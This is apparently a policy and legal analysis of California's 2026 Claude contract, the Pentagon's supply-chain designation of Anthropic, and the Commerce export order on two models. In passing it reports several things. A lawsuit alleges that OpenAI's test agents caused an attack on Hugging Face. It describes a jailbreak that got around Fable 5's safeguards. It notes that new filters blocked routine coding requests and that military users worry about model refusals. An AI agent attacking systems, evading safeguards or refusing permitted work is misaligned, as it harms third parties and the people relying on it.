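In a hypothetical example, 1,000 seats at $40 a month each would cost a department $480,000 a year at full price and $240,000 at half price. If each employee also ran up $30 a month in undiscounted usage charges, the department would pay another $360,000 a year. The discount would then cut its total bill from $840,000 to $600,000, or by about 29%. If usage later doubled, the bill would rise to $960,000, more than the department would have paid at full price before the increase.

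*Claude 3 AI Software Licenses*, an entry on the contract-tracking website Govly, gives a public figure for one local purchase. Orange County awarded Anthropic a $72,000 contract without competition for August 2025 to July 2028, an average of $24,000 a year. The entry does not give the number of licenses, so the price per license can't be calculated from it.

*OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Anthropic offers US governments a 40% discount. California's discount is larger. If both discounts applied to the same $40 seat, California would pay $20 and other governments $24. Both prices are far above the $1 price that the GSA (2025) announced for federal agencies.

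Agencies also have to account for the state's own charges. CDT's published rates add 4.81% to the vendor's price for Amazon cloud services, one of the older ways to get Claude. To compare that route with SITeS, an agency would need to know what fee, if any, applies to each.

The state has not announced a total value for the agreement. A total would be hard to estimate because spending depends on how many seats agencies order and perhaps on how heavily they use them.

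### Data terms

The two announcements also don't specify who may use the information state workers give Claude. The state's standard terms cover at least some of this. According to Dennis Noone, a journalist who reported on state technology purchasing, the subjects of the general provisions include the ownership of training data, rights to data the state generates and what contractors may do with state data.

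A second set of provisions covers subjects including AI security and the confidentiality of prompts. The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language* requires those terms when a risk assessment and a CDT consultation find a moderate or high risk. A vendor cannot change either set without the state's approval.

An office that buys Claude for low-risk work might therefore have only the general provisions, unless the SITeS contract adds more. This is another reason an agency's own risk rating matters. Staff who use Claude to draft letters can easily paste in a resident's medical or financial details, which makes the use no longer low risk.

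### How Anthropic was chosen

CDT was planning a statewide AI contract well before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public. In its July 2025 advice, it told agencies it was creating central contracts with AI vendors so that they could buy with "just a purchase order". In December it opened the process to companies.

BidPulsar's *Invitation to Negotiate (ITN)* (2025), a listing on a website that tracks government bids, dates the invitation to 12 December 2025. In an ITN, the state asks companies for proposals and then negotiates with the ones it considers suitable. CDT first set a deadline of 20 January but extended it several times, and the listing gives a final date of 31 March 2026.

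CDT wanted discounts negotiated in advance and products that worked together, rather than a list of separately priced items, according to BidPulsar's *Statewide IT Shared Services for Enterprise GenAI Tools, Services and Productivity Solutions* (2025). CDT could also select more than one company. Starbridge (2025), another bid tracker, adds that companies had to meet requirements for security and data location and show that other customers had used their products. The expected contract term was three years, with two optional one-year extensions. If Anthropic's contract follows that plan, it could last until mid-2031.

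Anthropic's contract very probably came from this invitation, although the state's announcements do not say so. The invitation was for SITeS contracts, and Anthropic received one. Newsom's office also described the SITeS portal in the same words as the invitation, including "improving operational efficiency, enhancing data security, and optimizing state worker experience".

This makes it unlikely that California simply gave Anthropic the contract after the Pentagon turned against the company. It is still unclear why Anthropic was first, because the announcements do not name the other applicants or describe how CDT compared them. Anthropic may have made the best offer, or it may just have finished negotiating sooner.

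### "Just didn't come up"

According to The Next Web, Given said the federal label never came up in the negotiations. That may seem surprising, since Trump and Hegseth had posted their directives a month before the final deadline for proposals.

Given's account is still plausible. The contract did not need a clause about a label that did not apply to California's own purchases, and Anthropic had little reason to mention the label to a new customer. But Given was describing talks between the state and the company, so CDT's lawyers or security staff may have discussed the label among themselves.

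Asking about the label would still have been reasonable, because federal action against Anthropic could disrupt the service California was buying. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* noted that the Trump administration had also limited the release of the company's most advanced models, although it had since let Anthropic restore some access to one of them, Mythos 5. A department that relies on a particular model would want to know what Anthropic must provide if the government orders that model withdrawn. Neither announcement mentions a guarantee for that case.

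### Dependence and competition

The free help from Anthropic's developers could make it harder for agencies to stop using Claude. If the developers design a department's procedures around Claude, the department would have to redo some of that work and retrain employees before using another product. Anthropic could then offer a smaller discount in the next contract, knowing that many departments would rather pay more than switch.

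Given defended the agreement as a way to use the state's buying power. According to PYMNTS, he told Politico that many departments would switch their usage to the new contract, adding, "that's very much our intent". He said the state wanted the best possible price because agencies were going to use the tool more. Tiffany Angulo, the CDT deputy director responsible for technology purchasing, said a single statewide agreement also spares departments a long procurement process.

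Given's remark could cover both departments that already use Claude and departments that would give up a competing product to get the discount. Those already using Claude can move to the cheaper contract without becoming more dependent on Anthropic. When a department gives up a competing product, Anthropic gains a customer and the state's choice of vendor becomes more concentrated.

The state's best answer is that agencies can still buy from other companies. By early November, the California Department of Technology's *CDT Procurement Exchange*, an online catalog of AI products available through statewide contracts, listed six suppliers of general productivity tools. The listings show that Anthropic had competition, though they do not give agencies permission to buy. Agencies that have already built their work around Claude would still face the cost of switching, which they could limit by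 keeping their instructions and records in a form that another model can use.

### Effects on state workers

Newsom said in the announcement that AI "should not replace the human work of government", and CDT also emphasized that Claude was there to assist employees. Neither described a contract term that would protect jobs. A department could keep that promise narrowly, by laying nobody off, and still leave positions empty because Claude had reduced the work.

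Labor rules give state employees some protection. In its 2025 guidance, CDT required managers to work with their labor relations offices and complete any required union notice or bargaining before introducing AI tools. The SITeS ordering instructions do not repeat this, though they require agencies to follow applicable laws. A manager who reads only those instructions could miss this requirement, so it would help if CDT added it.

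The free training is also useful. In a PYMNTS survey of hourly workers earning up to $25, nearly 60% said they had received no training on new automation or AI tools. The survey was not about California's state employees, but it suggests that employers often introduce such tools without preparing staff. According to *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants* (Faisal, 2026), CDT says it has trained more than 3,600 state employees in generative AI since 2024. That is a small part of a workforce of more than 200,000.

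### Uptake and the OpenAI agreement

As of early December, California does not appear to have published the number of Claude seats agencies had bought under the agreement. Newsom's August update on government efficiency repeated three of the uses announced in June but gave no results for them. It did include figures for other projects, reporting, for example, that 15,000 taxpayers had used a new tax filing tool in its first peak period and that a hiring pilot had cut the time spent screening and interviewing candidates by 75%. Six weeks was probably too soon to measure the effects of a new Claude contract, but the state could have counted the orders, and the motor vehicle department had been using Claude since before June.

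On 4 December, OpenAI announced its own statewide agreement in *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*. State and local agencies get 50% off usage of ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organizations, with no monthly fee per user and no minimum number of seats or minimum spending. Faisal reported that the deal also runs through SITeS and includes access for government programmers who want to build OpenAI's models into their own services. Agencies order with the same Form 20A, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026) lists an information session for them on 10 December.

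An office that wants to give AI to many occasional users may prefer OpenAI's discount to Anthropic's. With Claude, an agency pays for each seat even if the employee rarely uses it. With ChatGPT, an employee who never logs in costs nothing, but a few heavy users could run up a large bill. For heavy users, the better deal depends on whether Anthropic charges separately for usage and on each company's rates.

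Faisal also reported that OpenAI promised not to train its models on agencies' data. As with the Claude deal, neither side announced a total value or an expected number of users.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, a few weeks before the deal. According to Constantin, the state alleges that AI agents the company was testing caused a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so the lawsuit did not require CDT to avoid the company. But the allegations concern how OpenAI controls its AI systems, so they are more relevant to an ordinary state office than the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits on military use.

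## Whether a federal label can bind a state buyer

No federal law stopped California from buying Claude in June, because the § 4713 designation applied only to federal purchases. It is harder to say whether the federal government could have extended the exclusion to California. It could not simply have ordered the state to comply, but Congress could have regulated Anthropic itself or put conditions on federal grants, and the Pentagon can set terms for state bodies that work for it.

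### Federal orders to state officials

In 1993, Congress required background checks on people buying handguns. Until a national system was ready, local police chiefs and sheriffs had to make a reasonable effort to check each buyer within five business days. Sheriffs Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona objected to doing this federal work. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with them 5–4 in *Printz v. United States* (1997).

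Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the federal government may not command state officers, "or those of their political subdivisions" (which include cities and counties), to run a federal regulatory program. The government argued that the checks were a small, temporary burden with an important purpose. Scalia answered that courts should not weigh burdens against benefits when the whole object of a law is to direct state officials. He also thought voters would blame the sheriff for wrongly refusing a buyer, even if the mistake came from a federal database.

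Lawyers call this the anticommandeering rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* traces it to a case about a law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or pass certain legislation.

Congress cannot directly order state legislatures to act or not to act. An order to stop buying a product is of the second kind, because it tells a state not to act. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept states from authorizing sports betting. The law's defenders argued that the earlier cases covered only commands to do something, but Justice Samuel Alito called that distinction "empty", because Congress can give neither kind of order.

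Under *Murphy*, Congress may still regulate something that states and private parties both do, as long as it treats them alike. If Congress banned a dangerous chemical for everyone, a state laboratory would have to stop using it too. Hegseth's designation was not a general law like that, and it could not impose more on a state than Congress had authorized.

### The state as a customer

When a state buys or sells things, courts often treat it more like a business than a government. The U.S. Supreme Court did so in *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), a case about a cement plant that South Dakota had run for more than 50 years. During a shortage in 1978, the plant began serving the state's residents first. Reeves, a Wyoming concrete company that bought about 95% of its cement there, had to cut production by 76%.

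Reeves sued under the Commerce Clause of the Constitution, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts also use the clause to stop states from discriminating against outside businesses. The Supreme Court ruled for South Dakota, five to four. It held that the clause limits a state when it regulates a market, but not when it takes part in one and chooses its trading partners.

Newsom's office stressed that Anthropic is Californian, so a competitor from another state might complain of favoritism. *Reeves* protects California from that complaint, because it generally allows a state to favor local companies when it spends its own money. But the opinion described this freedom as applying "in the absence of congressional action", so it would not protect California from a valid federal statute.

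The *Boston Harbor* case (1993) is more useful to California because it did involve a federal statute. A court had ordered a Massachusetts water agency to clean up the harbor, a project expected to cost $6.1 billion over ten years. The court had made no allowance for delays caused by strikes, so the agency required every contractor to accept a labor agreement with a ten-year promise not to strike. Nonunion employers argued that this conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main federal law on unions and collective bargaining.

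The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. Massachusetts was managing its own property and trying to finish one job quickly and cheaply. A private owner could have required the same agreement, so requiring it did not by itself mean the state was regulating labor relations.

The Claude purchase fits this description well. California negotiated a discount on office software that its agencies may choose to buy, and the contract does not control which AI private companies use.

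### When a purchasing rule goes too far

Wisconsin kept a list of companies that had violated the National Labor Relations Act three times in five years, and refused to buy from them for three years. The state added Gould Inc. in 1982 for violations by divisions that were outside Wisconsin and that Gould no longer owned. It also refused to buy other companies' products if they contained Gould parts.

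In *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down Wisconsin's ban on state purchases from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law. Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its money. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the ban was "tantamount to regulation" because its purpose was to punish labor violations, and Congress had assigned a federal board to enforce labor law. He added that states' freedom as market participants comes from the Commerce Clause and does not let them interfere with a federal statute.

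In 1996, Massachusetts put pressure on Burma's military government by generally barring state bodies from buying from companies that did business with the country. Three months later, Congress passed narrower sanctions and let the president add to them if repression got worse, or suspend them if national security required it.

In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that federal law preempted the Massachusetts statute. The statute weakened the president's position in negotiations, because he could not offer Burma's rulers access to the whole American economy while one state kept its own boycott. It also penalized trade that Congress had deliberately left unrestricted.

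A footnote in *Crosby* is probably the best support for a federal argument against California. Justice David Souter thought it unlikely that Congress wanted Massachusetts to "act at odds with the President's judgment of what national security requires". Federal lawyers could argue that California did the same when it contracted with a company the defense secretary considered a threat.

I think the argument fails, mainly because the statutes are so different. Congress gave the president control over economic pressure on Burma across the national economy, while Section 4713 gives an agency head control over that agency's purchases. Claude on a computer at the Department of Motor Vehicles does not put a Pentagon system at risk, so California's purchase does not undo the protection the exclusion is meant to provide.

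Souter also reasoned that when Congress writes sanctions, it chooses what to leave legal as well as what to forbid. Congress limited § 4713 to federal purchasing and left other customers free to buy. By that reasoning, the limit helps California.

The government could reply that California's money makes it easier for Anthropic to keep refusing the Pentagon's terms. But Section 4713 exists to keep risky products out of federal systems, not to reduce a company's income until it gives in, and the argument would support Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it.

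Wisconsin and Massachusetts also withheld business because of what companies did elsewhere, whereas California bought a product it wanted to use. This difference helps California's case but isn't decisive. If California made a policy of buying from companies because the federal government had labeled them, it would look less like the buyer in *Boston Harbor*, which was only trying to get a project built. Newsom's March press release, which complained about federal "contracting missteps", would be evidence of such a policy, but weak evidence about the June purchase, because CDT had invited proposals in December 2025, before the dispute became public.

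Newsom's March order is closer to the Wisconsin law in its plan to exclude contractors over court rulings on privacy or civil liberties. If the ruling concerned a federal law with its own full set of penalties, an excluded company could argue that California was adding another punishment, as Wisconsin had.

### What Congress could do

Congress could stop California from buying Claude by regulating the product or its maker. Under *Murphy*, a federal law overrides state law only if the Constitution gives Congress power over the subject and the law regulates private actors, not states. A ban on selling a particular AI model to anyone would probably pass both tests, because companies sell AI services across state lines. For example, the 2026 federal limits on releasing Anthropic's most advanced models applied to the company, but they also affected states, which could not buy a model that Anthropic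 was not allowed to release.

A law that barred only state governments from buying Claude would be much easier to challenge. The majority in *Murphy* remarked that it would be "unusual" to keep states out of commercial activities open to private parties, and that it was unclear what could justify doing so. Congress might instead forbid Anthropic to sell to states. That law would formally regulate a company, but a court would have to decide whether it was really an order to the states.

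### Conditions on federal money

Congress can also attach conditions to the money it gives states, though a state can turn the money down. In a separate opinion in *Printz*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed to highway safety grants as an example of how Congress could lawfully get local help with background checks.

The usual limits on funding conditions come from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. A condition must serve the general welfare, relate to the purpose of the money, and be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting. It cannot require states to violate the Constitution or put so much financial pressure on them that they have no real choice.

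In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the court found for the first time that Congress had put too much pressure on states. States that refused to expand Medicaid risked losing all their federal Medicaid money, which could have cost a state more than 10% of its budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head". In *Dole*, South Dakota had risked less than half of 1% of its budget.

Congress could therefore probably bar states from spending a technology grant on Claude, if it stated the condition clearly. It probably could not take away all of California's Medicaid money because staff at the motor vehicle department use Claude.

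The federal government already has a rule like this for Chinese telecommunications equipment. Under 2 CFR 200.216 (eCFR, *Prohibition on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment or services*), anyone who receives a federal grant or loan, directly or through a state, may not spend that money on certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision or Dahua. The rule also covers systems in which such equipment is a substantial or essential part. Congress ordered the ban in the defense authorization act for 2019, and it took effect for grant recipients in August 2020, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Restrictions*.

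The defense secretary can add companies to the ban, but the rule covers only telecommunications and video surveillance, and Claude is not that kind of product. The secretary must also reasonably believe that an added company is owned by, controlled by or connected to the government of a covered foreign country. Hegseth's case against Anthropic did not depend on foreign control.

No general grant rule appears to do the same for § 4713 designations, and 2 CFR 200.216 does not mention that law. The nearest equivalent, in grant regulations reproduced by Tennessee Tech, a public university, restricts contracts with parties "debarred, suspended, or otherwise excluded from" federal assistance programs. A § 4713 exclusion appears to fall outside that wording because it removes a supplier from federal purchases, not grant programs. The answer would probably change if an agency formally debarred Anthropic,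 because debarment normally excludes a company from federal contracts and grants generally.

A president can sometimes add a purchasing condition without a new law. In 2001, George W. Bush ordered that federally funded construction projects could not require labor agreements like the one in *Boston Harbor*. Unions sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2002, in a case described in a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. FMLink's *Supreme Court upholds ruling prohibiting mandatory project labor agreements* (2003) reports the end of the case, but its headline is wrong because the Supreme Court only declined to hear the case.

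Trump could try something similar with Claude, but the agencies would need legal authority to impose the condition, and they could not easily add it to grants that states had already accepted. A condition that just repeated the presidential directive would also risk violating Judge Lin's permanent injunction.

### Medicaid staff

Suppose 200 employees in California's Medicaid program use Claude to summarize policy documents, at $20 a month each. This would cost $48,000 a year. The federal government usually pays half of a state's ordinary Medicaid administration costs, so its share would be $24,000.

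The § 4713 designation does not stop California from claiming that share. By contrast, the telecommunications ban prevents Medicaid Fraud Control Units, the state teams that investigate fraud by health care providers, from using their federal awards to buy covered Huawei equipment. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Prohibition on Federal Funding of Certain Telecommunication & Video Surveillance Services* (2020) gives these units guidance on following the ban. Other Medicaid staff come under somewhat different grant rules, but neither group appears to face a rule against Claude.

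The federal health secretary could also refuse to pay for Claude, because Medicaid law covers only administrative costs that the secretary finds necessary. If the secretary's only reason was Trump's order, California could cite Lin's ruling. If the secretary had a better reason and won, California would lose the $24,000 but could still buy Claude with its own money.

### A university laboratory

A public university laboratory that designs sensors under a Pentagon contract is in a weaker position, because the § 4713 designation keeps Anthropic out of that work. The anticommandeering rule does not help the university, because it chose to accept the contract. California's security officer could declare the federal label improper, but that would not change the contract's terms.

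The telecommunications rules cover more of a university's operations. Virginia Tech's *Federal Prohibitions on Purchase of Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* describes both the grant rule and a Pentagon contract rule on such equipment. Stony Brook University's *Telecommunications Equip* explains that a separate federal contract clause applies even if the university does not use the equipment on its government work. A university could therefore lose a federal contract for using a Huawei system in its student housing office, but not for using Claude there.

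The type of funding also matters, because § 4713 covers purchases and the Pentagon pays for much university research through grants. A laboratory with a grant would have to check the grant's terms, but could be free to use Claude even if a laboratory with a contract at the same university was not. To avoid mistakes, the university could give the contract team a different AI tool.

### A city clerk's office

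Suppose a city clerk buys Claude seats with city money to help draft council minutes. *Printz* covers local officials, so the federal government could not order the clerk to check the Pentagon's exclusions before buying software, or to cancel the seats because of those exclusions. The city council could order the clerk to cancel them, because the anticommandeering rule limits only the federal government.

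The clerk may also run elections with the help of a federal grant passed on by the state. The telecommunications ban would still apply to that money once it reached the city, so the clerk could not spend it on a Hikvision camera to guard stored ballots. The ban would not rule out Claude. The clerk would still have to show that an AI assistant was a proper use of election money, a requirement unrelated to the Pentagon's label.

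### Federal plans to override state AI laws

The Trump administration has been trying to limit state regulation of AI, but has so far exempted state purchasing. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed White House advisers to draft a law overriding state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The draft had to exempt otherwise lawful state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI", and the White House kept that exemption in the proposal it sent Congress in March.

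Other parts of the order have no such exception. It required the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also required agencies to consider making other grants conditional on states either not passing conflicting AI laws or agreeing not to enforce them.

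A contract to buy Claude is hard to describe as an onerous AI law. Newsom's March order is more open to that challenge. A challenge to its sections on giving state employees AI tools and on watermarking seems unlikely because they apply only to state offices, though Cleary Gottlieb thought even those might be challenged as "onerous". The proposed certifications on harmful bias are a more obvious target because companies would have to complete them.

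Members of Congress have since written broader proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as "related to AI development". Buying a finished assistant would not normally count as AI development, but the bill might override state rules about what vendors must build into their models.

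Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft in September that would also override state AI laws. The draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, which could matter more to state buyers. If the government blocked a version of Claude, it would be regulating Anthropic, and California could not buy that version even if the bill left the state's purchasing laws unchanged. Congress does not appear to have passed either draft by early December.

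## State and federal treatment of Anthropic compared

When Newsom announced the Claude purchase, the federal government was divided over Anthropic. Several civilian agencies had been asking for the company's newest model since April, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was already using it. The sharpest disagreement was between the Pentagon's leaders and other state and federal buyers.

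### Federal interest in Mythos

In April, Anthropic gave about 40 organizations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. Agencies that help protect banks and power grids wanted to use it to find weaknesses before attackers did.

On 14 April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent Cabinet departments, including the Pentagon, an email headed "Mythos Model Access". He told them that OMB was setting up protections that would let agencies start using Mythos, according to *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg story carried by the Miami Herald.

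Some headlines made this sound more settled than it was. Barbaccia gave no date and wrote only of "potentially releasing a modified version" of the model. Three days later, an OMB spokesperson said the office was making no policy changes and was not giving agencies access to anything (Nextgov/FCW, *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'*, 2026).

Amodei went to the White House that same Friday to meet chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In March, Bessent had announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products, but by April the department wanted to use Mythos to look for flaws in its software. Both sides went into the meeting hoping to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other agencies, according to Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026),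 and both called it productive afterwards. Some officials remained hostile, and one complained that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

Two unnamed sources said the NSA was using Mythos, and one of them said its use was spreading within the Pentagon (Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)). Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. April news reports also said NASA was starting to deploy the model, but the evidence for that is weaker, and neither Axios' story on the NSA nor Bloomberg's on the OMB email mentions it.

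The NSA's use of Mythos is awkward for Hegseth because his department's lawyers were arguing in court that relying on Anthropic endangered national security, and the removal memorandum of 5 March covered all of the Pentagon's systems. The NSA may have had an exemption, or may have received Mythos without a purchase that § 4713 covers.

A partial defense is that an agency scanning its own networks for flaws can work around a model that refuses a request, while a commander in the middle of an operation may not have time. But by June, TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* described work much closer to combat. Anthropic's policy for national security customers already allowed offensive cyber operations, so the company could support such planning without giving up either of its usage restrictions.

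Federal civilian use also grew. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defense of federal civilian networks, had no access to Mythos in April, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By early July, a week after California's announcement, CISA was using it to search government code for bugs that spies or criminals could exploit. Two people familiar with the audits said the searches had already found many vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which had ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools in March.

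### The Pentagon's withdrawal

The Pentagon's leaders, by contrast, kept moving work off Anthropic's models. On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had set itself a deadline of 1 September, so it was running a few weeks late.

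On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Six days later, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that the military had already replaced Claude without affecting operations. Claude had been part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Sankar said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

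Both men had reasons to describe the change as painless. Sankar's company sells the software in which the models were swapped, and Michael had led the negotiations that failed. Michael also said that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster.

An unnamed official was less satisfied with GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The difference partly reflects the platform's limits, because the official also complained that they couldn't build AI agents or connect the tool to an email inbox.

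It is also unclear whether the NSA gave up Mythos. Michael's 90% estimate was for the military's classified systems, and he singled out Maven and Palantir's other work. If the NSA kept the model, the Pentagon's statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools was too broad.

Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whichever company made it, because the leading developer can change from month to month. California took a similar risk by announcing a half-price statewide contract for Claude in June and a second, with OpenAI, only in December. Its risk was smaller because state agencies could still buy other products and did not need Claude for combat.

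Even in September, administration officials described Anthropic differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on September 2, "We trust Anthropic", and called the company "back on the right side". According to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026), Michael posted the next day that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defense industry. The two statements are compatible because Lutnick's department had settled a different dispute with Anthropic over the summer.

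### The June export controls

That dispute began at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, when Anthropic received a government order about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a small group of approved organizations.

The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for all customers that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which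 other public models could also do, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

The Commerce Department's letter was an "is informed" notice under its own export rules, the Export Administration Regulations, according to the Harvard Law Review. Such a notice requires a company to get a license for a particular activity and takes effect immediately. Under the same regulations, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen on American soil has legally exported it to the country that citizen comes from. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

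According to an analysis in Lawfare, the order had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike the "legally dubious" supply chain label. But the Harvard Law Review essay questioned whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Just Security, an online law journal, said the likely authority for the order covers activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had used that authority fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, products quite different from a chatbot that repairs code.

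*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. When Newsom announced California's purchase soon afterwards, nobody outside Anthropic's approved group could use either model. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

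In return, Anthropic agreed to add filters that block harmful cybersecurity requests and to let the government evaluate models before release, MeriTalk reported. It also agreed to share information about jailbreaks and put resources into joint safety research.

| | § 4713 designation | Export control order |
|---|---|---|
| Department | The Pentagon | Commerce |
| Main concern | Anthropic might limit or change what Claude does for the military | Users might get around Fable 5's safeguards |
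| What it covered | Anthropic as a supplier for Pentagon work | Two models |
| Who lost access | Pentagon offices, and contractors on Pentagon work | Every customer |
| Effect on a California office using state money | None | No access to Fable 5 until 1 July |
| Status in early December | In force | Lifted on 30 June |

The Pentagon acted because it thought Anthropic put too many limits on its models, while Commerce acted because it worried that the limits on Fable 5 were too easy to evade. A company could satisfy both departments by giving the military unrestricted use and the public a tightly restricted version, but Anthropic could not satisfy the Pentagon by improving its safeguards.

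The export order affected California more directly than the label did, although it did not mention states. An office that bought Claude on 29 June would have had to use Opus 4.8 or another older model. Those models were good enough for drafting letters, and few offices could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for only a few days before the export order.

State employees who repair software had more reason to pay attention, because for several weeks after Fable 5 returned, the new filters sent some routine coding and debugging requests to Opus 4.8. CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services used Claude for that kind of work, though the state has not identified which models they used. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that relied on a restricted model, including tools that switch to the newest version automatically, advice that state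 agencies could also follow.

### What each buyer needed

In April, an administration official told Axios that the Pentagon did not want Anthropic because it did not want a supplier telling it what to do. Civilian agencies did want Anthropic, and the official gave the example of the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid: "So you want Anthropic." Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that most of the Pentagon's concerns do not apply to non-military work.

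California's needs were similar to the Department of Energy's. State employees used Claude to serve drivers, handle internal Medicaid work and find flaws in the state's software. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not affect this work, and the ban on mass surveillance of Americans would rarely affect it.

The Pentagon wanted AI for weapons, intelligence and command systems, where speed can matter a lot. Sankar said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person with AI four hours. If the model refused a request during that work, the planners could lose much of the time they had saved. If Claude refused to help a Department of Motor Vehicles employee write a letter, the employee could write it without Claude.

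One supplier can therefore reasonably be acceptable to California and unacceptable to the Pentagon. This follows most easily from the D.C. Circuit majority's theory that the risk is Anthropic's training or policies denying the military a function it wants. The product is the same for both buyers, but a refusal would have very different consequences for each.

The Pentagon's other theory, that Anthropic would be willing to hide its own moral and political judgments in a model it delivers to a customer, would apply to California too. If that were true, the state would have good reason to keep the model away from Medicaid files. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The NSA and CISA also trusted its models with security work, which suggests that some federal specialists did not share the fear or thought they could manage the risk.

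Anthropic could not switch off a model it had delivered to the military, but it could switch off its commercial service, and it did so for Fable 5 within hours of receiving the Commerce order. California's offices probably use that service, so a sudden shutdown is a more realistic danger for them than it was for the Pentagon. The consequences would usually be milder, such as a slower reply to a driver or a delayed summary of a policy document.

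Privacy is also a greater concern in a state office. Anthropic's policy was to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. A health agency would need to know whether that policy covered its staff accounts before letting employees enter patient information.

The two buyers' needs could also overlap. Suppose a state police force wanted Claude to combine license plate records, phone data and social media posts to track people who attend protests. Anthropic's surveillance ban could prevent that, and California would face the question that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon, whether a supplier or an elected government decides how to use a lawful tool. Many Californians would welcome the ban, but the Pentagon's argument about democratic control would still apply. The statewide contract is for low-risk office work, so this is unlikely to come up there.

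### Why California bought Claude

Newsom had political reasons to choose Anthropic. The Next Web reported that he was widely expected to run for president in 2028 and had explicitly contrasted his approach to AI with the Trump administration's. His office criticized federal "contracting missteps" in March. A half-price deal with a company Trump had called "RADICAL LEFT" would fit a presidential campaign that drew that contrast.

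But this evidence shows only that Newsom stood to gain from the purchase. His announcement did not mention the federal label, which is strange if he meant to defy it. CDT's head, Given, had some reason to play down politics when saying that the label never came up, but the competition had begun before the dispute became public.

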